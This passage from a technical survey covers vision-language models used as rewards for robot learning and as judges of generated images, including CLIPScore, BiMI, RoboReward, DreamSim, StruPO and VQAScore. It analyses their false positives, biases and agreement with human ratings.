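For a robot arm, the part of the picture that matters may be a small handle. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call CLIP-type rewards "fuzzy" because they capture roughly what a scene is about but miss details that decide success. In a simulated window-closing task, an arm trained on such a reward moved close to the window and stopped without touching the handle. In another task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be after opening a door, but left the door shut.

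Such positions look like the goal in a still picture. They are false positives, meaning the agent receives a reward for something it was not asked to do.

Fu and colleagues compared rewards on ten tasks from Meta-world, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. The task reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. They added similarity scores from CLIP or from LIV, an image-text model for robotics.

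| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity score alone, with or without a baseline prompt | 0% |
| Task reward alone | 37% |
| Task reward and LIV score | 28% |
| Task reward and CLIP score | 38% |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |

The rates average five training runs per task. LIV's score made learning worse, and CLIP's made almost no difference. The score alone led to 0% success on these tasks, unlike in the kneeling robot experiment. A body pose fills much of the frame and is easy to describe, while these tasks require precise contact with small objects.

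FuRL keeps the encoder fixed and trains two small networks on top of it to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. To find the first success, FuRL alternates control of the arm between the main agent and a second agent that doesn't use the similarity score. The second agent can move the arm out of positions where the main agent gets stuck by following the score. Alternating agents alone raised the average success rate with LIV from 28% to 54%, and adding the trained networks raised it to 76%.

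The method can speed up learning, but it still depends on a task reward that recognises success, and a sentence describing the task can't replace that reward.

### False positives and false negatives

A false negative, where a correct action gets no reward, is often less damaging than a false positive, where a wrong action gets one. Suppose the goal is to open a door 100 steps away, for a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that reward is worth $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ to the agent now. If the encoder fails to reward a useful step on the way, the agent still has the 0.37 as a reason to go on. But if the encoder gives 0.1 at every step for hovering near the door, staying there forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, so the agent has a strong reason never to open it.

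Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give a theoretical argument for the asymmetry. They treat the extra reward as an estimate of the reward the agent can still earn from a given state. When such estimates are cautious, earlier theory bounds how far the agent's performance can fall short of the best possible. Underestimates leave this bound intact, but even one overestimate can break the condition it depends on.

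They also identify two ways in which cosine similarity produces false positives. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar vectors, although the actions lead to different outcomes. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may get a high score for only picking up the tool. When they negated the instruction, reversed the recording or swapped the order of two steps, encoders they had fine-tuned on expert play still gave high scores.

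They then trained agents in three games that have few built-in rewards. Montezuma's Revenge is a difficult Atari game, Minigrid is a world of coloured shapes on a grid, and Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
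| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity score with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and the bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents rewarded with the similarity score did worse in all three games than agents given no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, they received rewards even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the encoder also missed many real successes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the game's abstract shapes being unlike the encoder's training images.

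BiMI, their remedy, pays only once per instruction, and only if the score passes a threshold $\hat q$ set from correct examples:

$$r=\max\left(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score}\ge\hat q\}-f,\;0\right)$$

Here $f$ is how often that instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. An instruction that passed 30% of the time gives a reward of 0.7, and one that passes constantly gives almost none. This nearly eliminated the rewards for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, however, even BiMI with the bonus scored well below an agent without any added reward.

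Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error by adding mistakes to a perfect judge. Adding small false rewards at a given percentage of places on the map did more damage than removing the same percentage of correct rewards. But a map has far more places than correct rewards, so equal percentages mean many more false positives than false negatives. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size. They acknowledge that their long tasks with few rewards may also exaggerate the harm.

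### Robot reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer robot reward models often use a generative judge, a vision-language model that takes a recording as input and outputs words or numbers. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these judges on 2,831 recordings from 14 kinds of robot. Each model rated the robot's progress over a whole recording from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the reference ratings.

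Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.69, while GPT-5 had 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robots, had 0.91. The weakest model had an average error of 1.61 points.

The errors behind these averages vary widely between collections of recordings. GPT-5's ranged from 0.28 to 1.37, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.37 to 1.49. Even the best model overall had an error of 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Each collection has its own robot, objects and camera position, so we can't tell from these results which of them causes the high errors. But replacing cosine similarity with a judge that answers in words doesn't remove the difficulty with unfamiliar scenes.

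Lee and colleagues then used two of the judges to train a real robot arm in settings that were not in their own model's training data. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

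With 20 attempts, 80% and 90% differ by only two drawers. The difference between the two automatic judges is much clearer, although their average errors on the benchmark were only 0.24 points apart.

Lee and colleagues needed examples of failure to train their judge, but robot recordings mostly show successes. They made failures by pairing a successful recording with a different instruction or by cutting it short. When they trained a smaller version of their model without these examples, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Both techniques address errors that Huang and colleagues found in cosine scores, which were high for wrong instructions and half-finished tasks.

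The two studies differ on whether a reward should be all-or-nothing. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that agents trained faster with a learned five-point rating than with a learned yes-or-no rating, while BiMI replaces a continuous score with a yes or no. The findings are compatible because the five-point rating is given once, at the end of an attempt, so an agent can't collect it repeatedly by hovering near the goal.

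CLIP can't produce the 1-to-5 ratings that the benchmark requires, so these error rates can't be compared directly with contrastive scores. *ReWiND* (2025) does include contrastive scores, comparing a reward model trained on robot demonstrations with LIV, a fine-tuned LIV and other models on 17 simulated tasks absent from training. It reports that its own model can also score failed attempts properly. The clearest numerical evidence on raw contrastive scores still comes from the older Minecraft and Meta-world results, where agents trained on those scores alone learned almost nothing.

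Robotics still uses contrastive scores as baselines and as a starting point for fine-tuning. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) cites LIV alongside newer models such as RoboReward and *Robometer* (2026), which learns from comparisons between recordings. Contrastive scores are now easier to find as the main reward in programs that draw than in general-purpose robot models.

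CLIP-style models may remain useful in simulation because they take little compute to run. The humanoid experiments needed a score for each of 10 million steps, which suits a small encoder. Training on the real arm took 6,000 steps in episodes of up to 70 steps, with one rating per episode. If every episode had run to its full length, training would have needed about 86 ratings, which a large generative judge can easily supply.

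Generative judges' scores also depend on wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same recording. A robot could then pass or fail depending on whether the user wrote "open the drawer" or "pull the drawer out".

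## Judging generated pictures and measuring similarity

Researchers who build image generators often report an average similarity score to show how well the pictures follow their prompts. They also use contrastive encoders to measure how much one picture resembles another. No system learns to exploit the score's errors unless someone trains it to raise the score, but even when the score is used only for measurement, its errors affect which picture or generator looks best.

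### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a grade for image captions:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,p)=2.5\,\max(\cos(u_x,v_p),\,0)$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between an image and its caption by 2.5, because the cosines in the original data ran from about 0 to 0.4 and this stretches them to between 0 and 1. It also puts "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human judgments but could put drawings at a disadvantage. A system's CLIPScore is the average over all its image-text pairs.

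Later papers use the name CLIPScore for numbers on other scales. *EPIG* (2026) reports the plain cosine, with values between 0.29 and 0.31, while *IMAGINE-E* (2025) appears to multiply it by 100. A cosine of 0.30 can appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30, and readers cannot compare CLIPScores from two papers without checking the formula and the encoder.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions. They tested it on 250 personal photographs that had never been online, each with two machine-written captions. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore was higher for the caption that most of the three raters preferred, while agreement among the raters was 93%. Comparing two captions for one photograph cancels the image offset. People who grade image generators instead compare several pictures for one text, so they can learn little from this result.

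CLIPScore also had a known weakness with texts that are not literal descriptions. When Hessel and colleagues compared plain captions with expressive ones written in the voice of a particular personality, people found the expressive caption more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain one 80% of the time. When both captions were expressive, its scores matched people's preferences 57% of the time, no better than choosing by length. It did better on captions for clip-art scenes, where it clearly beat chance but did not beat metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones.

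### Matching, ranking and comparing averages

Finding a picture's own prompt in a list is easier than ranking several pictures for one prompt, because image offsets affect only the ranking. Comparing the average scores of two generators reduces random errors, but a systematic difference between the generators remains. If generators $A$ and $B$ receive the same prompts, the prompt offsets cancel and the difference is

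$$\bar s_A-\bar s_B=(\bar\alpha_A-\bar\alpha_B)+(\bar\gamma_A-\bar\gamma_B)$$

Suppose generator $A$ has a house style that lowers its image offsets by 0.01 on average, but it follows prompts as well as $B$. If the score differences for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.001. $A$ would look worse by about ten standard errors, and adding prompts would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

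### Paintings, styles and visible defects

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* covers both matching and ranking. Its main collection, AI-Pastiche, has 953 paintings in various historical styles, made by 12 image generators from 73 prompts. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers used a language model to shorten the prompts. Nine versions of CLIP matched 86.6% to 89.6% of the paintings to the right prompt, compared with about 1.4% for random guessing.

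The prompts described very different subjects, so recognising the subject was probably enough in most cases. Given 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington and a summary for each, the nine versions found the right summary for 66% to 83% of the works.

The average cosine between a generated painting and its prompt was 0.278, a normal value for a good match. The paper gives the standard deviation as 0.344, which is almost certainly a mistake. For values between $a$ and $b$ with mean $\mu$, the standard deviation cannot exceed

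$$\sqrt{(b-\mu)(\mu-a)}$$

If the cosines fall between 0 and 0.4, the range Hessel and colleagues observed, their standard deviation can be at most 0.18. A standard deviation of 0.344 with no negative scores would require at least one cosine above 0.70. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, since 0.0344 is plausible, but this is a guess.

Despite the high matching accuracy, the researchers doubt that the cosine alone can rank different pictures for the same prompt, because such a ranking must also account for style and technical quality. They compared CLIP's scores with a survey in which people rated several pictures made from one prompt as good, neutral or bad. CLIP's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.38 to 0.44, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7 on average. One prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback. People marked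 down a picture with only one knight, but its CLIP score did not reflect the missing knight.

People also took visible defects, such as extra fingers and distorted bodies, into account in their ratings. A linear regression on CLIP's image vectors explained almost none of the variation in a human defect score. Combining the similarity score with the human defect score raised the best correlation with people's ratings from 0.437 to 0.497, so CLIP's score had left out something that mattered to the raters. The vectors may still hold information about defects that a linear regression can't extract. For example, Betser and colleagues' likelihood, which is not linear in the vector, was lower for generated pictures than for their originals.

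To test style recognition, the researchers compared each picture with prompts such as "an artwork in Baroque style". The nine versions chose the right style for 32% to 46% of the gallery's works. Always answering "Baroque" would have been right for about 23% of the works with a style label. Many errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, which people may also find hard to separate. One Post-Impressionist painting had a cosine similarity of 0.167 with its own style and 0.171 with "Academic".

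Paintings with similar subjects tended to be close together in CLIP's embedding space even when their styles differed. If a prompt asks for a harbour in the style of Monet, CLIP's score will therefore probably depend more on the harbour than on the style. The paper also concludes that CLIP performs poorly on historical periods, but its tables cover only styles and whole descriptions.

CLIP chose the intended style for 38% to 49% of the generated paintings, about as often as for real ones, but the researchers did not find the imitations convincing. They suspect that the generators share CLIP's biases, because many image generators use CLIP during training or generation. If so, a high score partly reflects those biases, even when no one has deliberately trained the generator to raise it.

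### Agreement with human ratings

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It correlated 12 metrics with human scores for 2,400 pictures generated from prompts in eight categories, such as colour, counting and spatial relations. CLIPScore's Spearman correlation ranged from 0.22 for counting to 0.54 for texture, and it never ranked among the two best metrics. For colour, its correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.77 for a metric based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about each object. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP often assigns a colour to the wrong object.

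Kasaei and colleagues also predicted the human scores from all 12 metrics together. CLIPScore's coefficient was zero or negative in seven of the eight categories, so it added little to the other metrics. But several of those metrics are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and may contain much of the same information.

They also criticise CLIPScore for its narrow range of values. A narrow range is not a problem in itself, because stretching the scale would leave every ranking unchanged. It matters only if how well pictures match their captions affects the score little compared with irrelevant differences, such as style.

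Smaller studies cover other kinds of pictures and prompts. *VCRScore* (2025) reports figures for grading captions, CLIPScore's original task. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) uses 955 pictures generated from real users' prompts. *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025) tests prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as what a chemical reaction looks like. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) reports expert ratings of pictures in several styles that illustrate simplified texts.

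| What people rated | Source | CLIPScore's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, two collections | *VCRScore* | 0.51 and 0.65 (Spearman) |
| Pictures for prompts about colour, counting, relations etc. | Kasaei and colleagues | 0.22 to 0.54 (Spearman) |
| Imitations of historical paintings | *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Pictures for real users' prompts | Nam and colleagues | 0.13 (Spearman) |
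| Pictures that require world knowledge | *Align Beyond Prompts* | 0.11 (Spearman) |
| Illustrations of simplified texts | *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* | 0.13 (Pearson) |

The rows differ in their raters, questions and pictures, so the table can't show that style or imagination causes the low values. Correlations also fall when the pictures are all of similar quality. The study of simplified texts found that alignment was best for 3D-rendered and artistic pictures and worst for technical ones, but this doesn't show whether CLIPScore was more accurate for one style than another.

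A larger encoder does not necessarily help. Nam and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.09 on the real users' prompts when they used a much larger version of CLIP.

People also disagree more about some pictures than others. *CulturalFrames* (2025) used prompts about particular cultures and found a correlation of 0.42 between different people's overall ratings. The best automatic metric reached 0.31, and CLIPScore did consistently worse than other metrics. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), also about culture, generators edited pictures in five steps. People's quality ratings fell by 44% on average, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. The edited pictures may still have contained what the prompt named, which would keep the score high.

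### Metaphors and feelings

A picture can match the words of a metaphor but miss its meaning. Koushik, Nazarieh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Mind's Eye* that most generators respond to that phrase by just adding an eye to the picture. They built a system in which a language model interprets a metaphor, writes a description of a suitable picture and revises it over ten rounds. Fifteen volunteers then chose the best pictures for 50 metaphors.

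GPT-4o received the most votes, 127, although its average CLIP score was only 0.230. The new system had the highest CLIP score, 0.296, but received 79 votes. Google's Imagen 3 scored 0.222 and received 75 votes. Versions with a smaller language model, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, scored between 0.25 and 0.29 and received 28 votes.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o's CLIP score because the new system keeps the picture with the highest combined reward, which includes CLIPScore. The system also measures CLIPScore against the description that its language model wrote. If GPT-4o's pictures were scored against the metaphor instead, the prompt offsets don't cancel. Koushik and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o's polished style influenced voters who were supposed to judge only meaning.

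For some purposes, matching the prompt hardly matters. *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025) asked people how well pictures would help them express their feelings. Their answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.03 with an image-text similarity score. The score came from BLIP-2, another image-text model, not CLIP.

### Comparing pictures with pictures

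An image encoder can also compare two pictures without any text. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (2025) describes the usual measures. CLIP-I is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for generated and source pictures. Another measure replaces CLIP with DINO, an encoder trained on images alone.

Comparing images with each other avoids the gap between image and text vectors, so these cosines are usually much higher than CLIPScore's and not comparable with them. Offsets still affect the scores. Ordinary scenes have high conformity, so if two pictures match a source's distinctive features equally well, the more ordinary one may score higher.

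Sanders and colleagues' 360 rock photographs, 12 of each of 30 kinds of rock, allow a closer comparison with human similarity judgements. People rated the similarity of pairs of photographs from 1 to 9, and the researchers measured the distance between CLIP's image vectors for all 64,620 possible pairs. CLIP's similarities correlated strongly with people's when averaged over pairs of rock types, but modestly for single pairs of photographs.

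Much of that difference may come from noise in the human data, since most pairs had only one or two ratings. Averaging over the 144 pairs between two types removes most of the noise, but it also hides errors that affect a single unusual rock.

Agreement with human ratings also varies by feature. One CLIP model's compressed similarity space correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for shininess and 0.76 for colourfulness, but it barely reflected red-green hue. The average correlation over eight features was 0.65 and would rise only to 0.73 without hue, so it is hard to tell from the average that one feature is almost missing.

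CLIP's space was still useful for predicting how people sort rocks. Sanders and colleagues used it in a standard psychological model, which assigns a new item to the category whose known examples it most resembles. The model explained 73% of the variation in people's choices with CLIP's space, 84% with a space built from human similarity ratings, and 90% with one built from GPT-4o's ratings. Hue evidently mattered little for most of these choices, but CLIP's space would work poorly for a task that depends on telling red rocks from green ones.

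DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu, Netanel Tamir, Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues released in 2023, learns similarity directly from human choices. People saw a reference picture and two generated variations, and chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The researchers kept about 20,000 such triplets on which people agreed, and used them to fine-tune DreamSim's encoders. With $d$ for the distance between two pictures, $r$ for the reference, $x^{+}$ for the chosen variation and $x^{-}$ for the rejected one, the training loss is

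$$L=\max\left(0,\;m-\left[d(r,x^{-})-d(r,x^{+})\right]\right)$$

The loss is zero when the rejected picture is further from the reference than the chosen one by at least the margin $m$. For example, if the margin is 0.05 and the rejected and chosen pictures are at distances of 0.30 and 0.28, the loss is 0.03, and training pushes the two distances further apart.

DreamSim is trained on human judgements of which of two pictures is more similar to a third, which CLIP's own training does not include. If an irrelevant offset brings the wrong variation closer to the reference, DreamSim's loss penalises it. But this method can correct only the errors that appear in the triplets. The variations in a triplet show the same kind of subject, and triplets on which people disagreed are left out. Judging whether a charcoal sketch of a robin is closer to a photograph of a robin or to a sketch of a sparrow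 is a different kind of comparison, and people might well disagree about it.

### How a high correlation can hide a penalty

A judge can agree well with people overall and still treat unusual pictures badly, because a correlation depends mostly on the ordinary pictures that fill most collections. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings for ordinary pictures. Another 5% of the collection consists of unusual pictures, which people rate just as highly on average. The judge scores them in the same way but subtracts a fixed penalty. If scores and ratings follow normal distributions, the results are:

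| Penalty, in standard deviations of the judge's scores | Correlation over the whole collection | Chance that an unusual picture outscores an ordinary one that people rate equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1% |

A penalty of one standard deviation barely changes the overall correlation, but it makes the unusual picture lose seven out of eight comparisons that should be even. Calculating the correlation for the unusual pictures alone would not reveal the penalty either, because subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the correlation at 0.80. To find the penalty, one has to compare the judge's scores for unusual and ordinary pictures that people rated equally.

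When only a few items are compared, by contrast, a single disagreement is easy to see. *IMAGINE-E* gives average scores for six image generators on prompts with photographic terms:

| Generator | CLIPScore | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 30.70 | 8.68 |
| Jimeng | 29.93 | 7.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.56 | 6.87 |
| DALL-E 3 | 29.31 | 5.90 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 28.88 | 7.08 |
| FLUX.1 | 28.49 | 9.38 |

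The paper describes CLIPScore as relatively consistent with human ratings here. This is true without FLUX.1, when the rank correlation is 0.70, but including FLUX.1 lowers it to −0.03, because FLUX.1 has the highest human rating and the lowest CLIPScore. People may have rated the pictures for attractiveness as well as accuracy, so FLUX.1's low CLIPScore is not necessarily an error about content, but ranking the generators by CLIPScore alone would still put people's favourite last.

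## Corrections and replacement judges

A correct picture can score low because of its image offset, because the encoder has learned little about its style, because a larger object dominates the picture's vector, or because the score compares only one vector for the picture with one for the text. These faults need different remedies. The easiest one changes only how CLIP's scores are combined.

### Subtracting a baseline

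One can remove a picture's image offset by scoring the picture against other prompts as well and subtracting the average. With $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for these baseline prompts, the corrected score is

$$r(x,p)=s(x,p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(x,p_k)$$

The image offset $\alpha(x)$ appears in both $s(x,p)$ and the average, so subtracting the average cancels it. If two images are compared on one prompt with the same baseline, the prompt offsets also cancel, and the ranking depends only on the interactions.

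Take the prompt "a wolf" and two pictures, a clear photograph of a husky and a charcoal drawing of a wolf, with these invented scores:

| Picture | "a wolf" | "a dog" | "a fox" | "an animal" | Minus "an animal" | Minus average of dog and fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a husky | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.01 | 0.000 |
| Drawing of a wolf | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.035 |

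The husky has the higher raw score, but both corrections reverse the ranking. "An animal" is a neutral baseline, like the one in goal-baseline regularisation for robots, while "a dog" and "a fox" are near-misses. If the baseline is a long list of varied prompts, subtracting it amounts to centring the text vectors, as whitening centres image vectors.

Results on the Winoground test suggest that offsets do distort rankings of real pictures. Each item has two pictures and two captions that combine the same words differently, for example by swapping who is angry and who is happy. In the text test, a model has to choose the right caption for each picture. In the image test, it has to choose the right picture for each caption. Both choices must be correct, so guessing passes 25% of items. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports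 that CLIP passed 27.8% of text tests but only 11.5% of image tests. We would expect an image result this far below guessing if one picture often scored higher for both captions, because one of the two choices would then be wrong.

Subtracting each picture's score for the other caption would remove this effect. Any item that passes the text test or the image test also passes the corrected image test, as adding the two inequalities in either test shows. CLIP passed the text test on 27.8% of items, the image test on 11.5% and both on 7.8%, so it passed at least one on $27.8+11.5-7.8=31.5\%$. Its image result would therefore rise from 11.5% to at least 31.5%. However, the two corrected choices are always both right or both wrong, so guessing would now pass 50% of items, and CLIP may still be unable to tell which picture fits even with the bias removed.

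Subtraction can also make a score worse, because the baseline scores contain errors of their own. Suppose the errors for different prompts are independent with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and image offsets have standard deviation $\sigma_\alpha$. The variance of the irrelevant part of a score changes from $\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_e^2$ to $\sigma_e^2(1+1/K)$, so subtraction helps only if

$$\sigma_\alpha>\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt K}$$

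If $\sigma_e$ is 0.01 and $\sigma_\alpha$ is 0.02, subtracting the mean score of six baseline prompts halves the irrelevant spread, from 0.022 to 0.011. But line drawings of one subject may have nearly equal offsets. If $\sigma_\alpha$ is only 0.003, subtracting the score of a single baseline prompt increases the spread from 0.010 to 0.014.

The wording of the baseline also matters. The baseline "a photo of an animal" would penalise photographs because they match the word "photo", and "a grey wolf" would subtract most of what the prompt asks for. In training, a system can also raise the corrected score by lowering the baseline score, so it is safer to keep part of the raw score in the reward, as with the robots.

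One student coursework project trained an image generator using CLIP's scores, with the scores for near-miss captions subtracted as a baseline. The students first tested CLIP's raw scores on 100 captioned pictures, with six near-misses for each. The true caption scored highest for only 36 pictures. For spatial relations the share was 17%, close to the 14% expected from guessing. Subtracting a baseline can't help where the raw scores don't distinguish the true caption from the near-misses. After one round of training, the generator was not clearly better than before.

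### Fine-tuning the encoder

Further training might help an encoder detect differences it misses. One method adds hard negatives, which are wrong pairs that closely resemble true ones. In CLIP's loss, a wrong caption affects training in proportion to its softmax share. At CLIP's scale of 100, a caption that scores 0.05 below the true one has $e^{-5}$ times the true caption's share, or less than 1%. A caption that scores only 0.005 below has 61%, so it affects training about 90 times as much.

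Near-miss captions only teach the model to choose between captions for one picture. If the model will be used as a reward, its training batches should also contain near-miss pictures, such as a drawing of a dog that the model must distinguish from a drawing of a wolf when given the caption "a wolf".

The natural remedy for an unfamiliar style is to train on pictures in that style, and MineCLIP's success in Minecraft suggests that this can work. The training pictures need to cover varied subjects, because Kempf and colleagues found that training on sketches of some classes did little to help their models recognise sketches of other classes.

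Specialised training can also weaken other abilities. Kang and colleagues' word-by-patch network was worse than CLIP at telling flower species apart, and the network that Yamada and colleagues added to CLIP made it worse at unnatural colours.

Some developers instead fine-tune models on people's preferences between generated pictures. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, and ImageReward starts from a BLIP model. Lin and colleagues compared them with similarity scores from models without this training. The first four rows of the table measure agreement with human judgements of whether pictures match their prompts, and the last two give the share of Winoground items passed. Higher is better in every row.

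| Test | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | BLIPv2 score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 49.1 | 72.3 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| EditBench | 60.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| COCO-T2I | 63.7 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 70.7 | 77.0 |
| TIFA160 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| Winoground, image test | 11.5 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 21.3 | 15.3 |
| Winoground, both tests | 7.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 12.8 |

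ImageReward matches human judgments better than the BLIPv2 score does in all four collections, but it passes fewer Winoground items. PickScore and HPSv2 show a similar but less consistent pattern. They also start from a larger CLIP model than the one CLIPScore uses, so fine-tuning is not the only difference. People choosing between two generated pictures may often decide by appearance, and such choices do little to train a model to distinguish who is angry from who is happy.

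None of these tests compares drawings with photographs, so they don't show whether preference training reduces a penalty on stylised images. It could increase the penalty if the people who supplied the preferences liked polished photographs best.

### Checking objects and relations separately

A fine-tuned CLIP-style model still represents the whole scene with one vector. A reward can instead check each requested object in its own region, so that a small cup counts as much as a large sofa.

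*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to train StruPO, a model that edits users' prompts before they go to an image generator. Prompt editors often add words like "cinematic" and "highly detailed", which can improve a picture's appearance but can also make the generator leave out an object or give it the wrong colour. StruPO deletes, reorders and inserts words, and its training rewards edits that produce attractive pictures with the requested content.

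StruPO first turns the prompt into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and the relations between them. For "a tiger wearing a gold crown", the objects are "tiger" and "gold crown", and the relation is "wearing". Parsers make mistakes, such as treating "Leica lens" in a description of a photograph as an object in the scene. To filter these out, StruPO generates one picture from the original prompt and discards doubtful phrases that a detector can't find in it. It keeps the main objects even if the picture lacks them.

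After each edit, the object detector GLIP gives a confidence for every object phrase. For each relation, the program cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains both objects, and the image-text model BLIP estimates the probability that the relation holds there. With $P_k$ for these confidences and $K$ for their number, the structural reward is

$$r_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(P_k)$$

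where $\phi$ is the logarithm with limits at both ends. The logarithm penalises a missing object heavily. Suppose one picture has confidences of 0.95 for the tiger and 0.10 for the crown, and another has 0.55 and 0.50. Both average 0.525. The average logarithms are −1.18 and −0.65 (if the lower limit doesn't cut them off), so the picture that probably contains both objects wins.

The full reward adds a score for appearance and a CLIP score for the whole picture. Each training step compares four edits of a prompt. It averages the rewards of three pictures per edit, because one picture may turn out well or badly by chance.

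To test how much the method depends on CLIP, Ye and colleagues also trained a version without it. They replaced CLIP's text encoder in the editor, dropped the CLIP score and used ImageReward instead of the appearance score, which relies on CLIP's image vectors. The table compares the versions on 2,000 prompts from Lexica, a collection of prompts for generated art. Promptist is an earlier prompt editor whose reward uses only whole-picture relevance and appearance. Recall is the percentage of requested objects or relations that GLIP and BLIP find.

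| Prompt editor | Object recall | Relation recall | Average | Gemini's rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 89.6 | 61.3 | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| StruPO without the structural reward | 89.2 | 61.1 | 75.1 | not reported |
| StruPO without CLIP in training | 91.4 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Full StruPO | 91.8 | 69.6 | 80.7 | 82.4 |

Removing CLIP lowers the average by 0.9 points, while removing the structural reward lowers it by 5.6, mostly because relation recall falls. The recall figures favour StruPO because the two models that produce them also supply its training reward. However, Gemini, which had no part in training, also rated StruPO highest.

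Human judges saw a smaller difference. Fifteen annotators compared pictures from StruPO and Promptist for faithfulness to the original prompt. StruPO won on 36% of prompts, lost on 27% and tied on the rest. For prompts with at least three relations, it won on 41% and lost on 25%.

The reward depends on what a scene graph can express. Ye and colleagues name counting, negation, emotion and metaphor among its weak points. For scenes with four or more objects, average recall fell from 80.7% to 74.8%. For prompts of 40 or more tokens, relation recall was 71.4% without reinforcement learning and 61.9% with it. A detector may also fail on an unusual crown or a rough sketch, and the paper doesn't report results by style.

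### The probability of "yes"

Generative judges can handle requests that don't fit into a list of objects and relations. *TIFA* (2023), an early method, generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that agree with the prompt.

Lin and colleagues replaced the list with a single question that contains the whole prompt $p$: "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no." A vision-language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

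$$\text{VQAScore}(x,p)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid x,\,q(p))$$

Here $q(p)$ is the question. Two pictures with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would both get the answer "yes", but the score still ranks the first above the second, as a reward must.

The best version, CLIP-FlanT5, joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 11 billion parameters. The language model processes the vectors for the image patches together with the question, so the question's wording can affect how the model uses each part of the image.

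| Test | CLIPScore | VQAScore with InstructBLIP | VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text test | 27.8 | 44.5 | 60.0 |
| Winoground, image test | 11.5 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Winoground, both tests | 7.8 | 28.5 | 46.0 |
| DrawBench | 49.1 | 82.6 | 85.3 |
| EditBench | 60.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| COCO-T2I | 63.7 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| TIFA160 | 54.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 |

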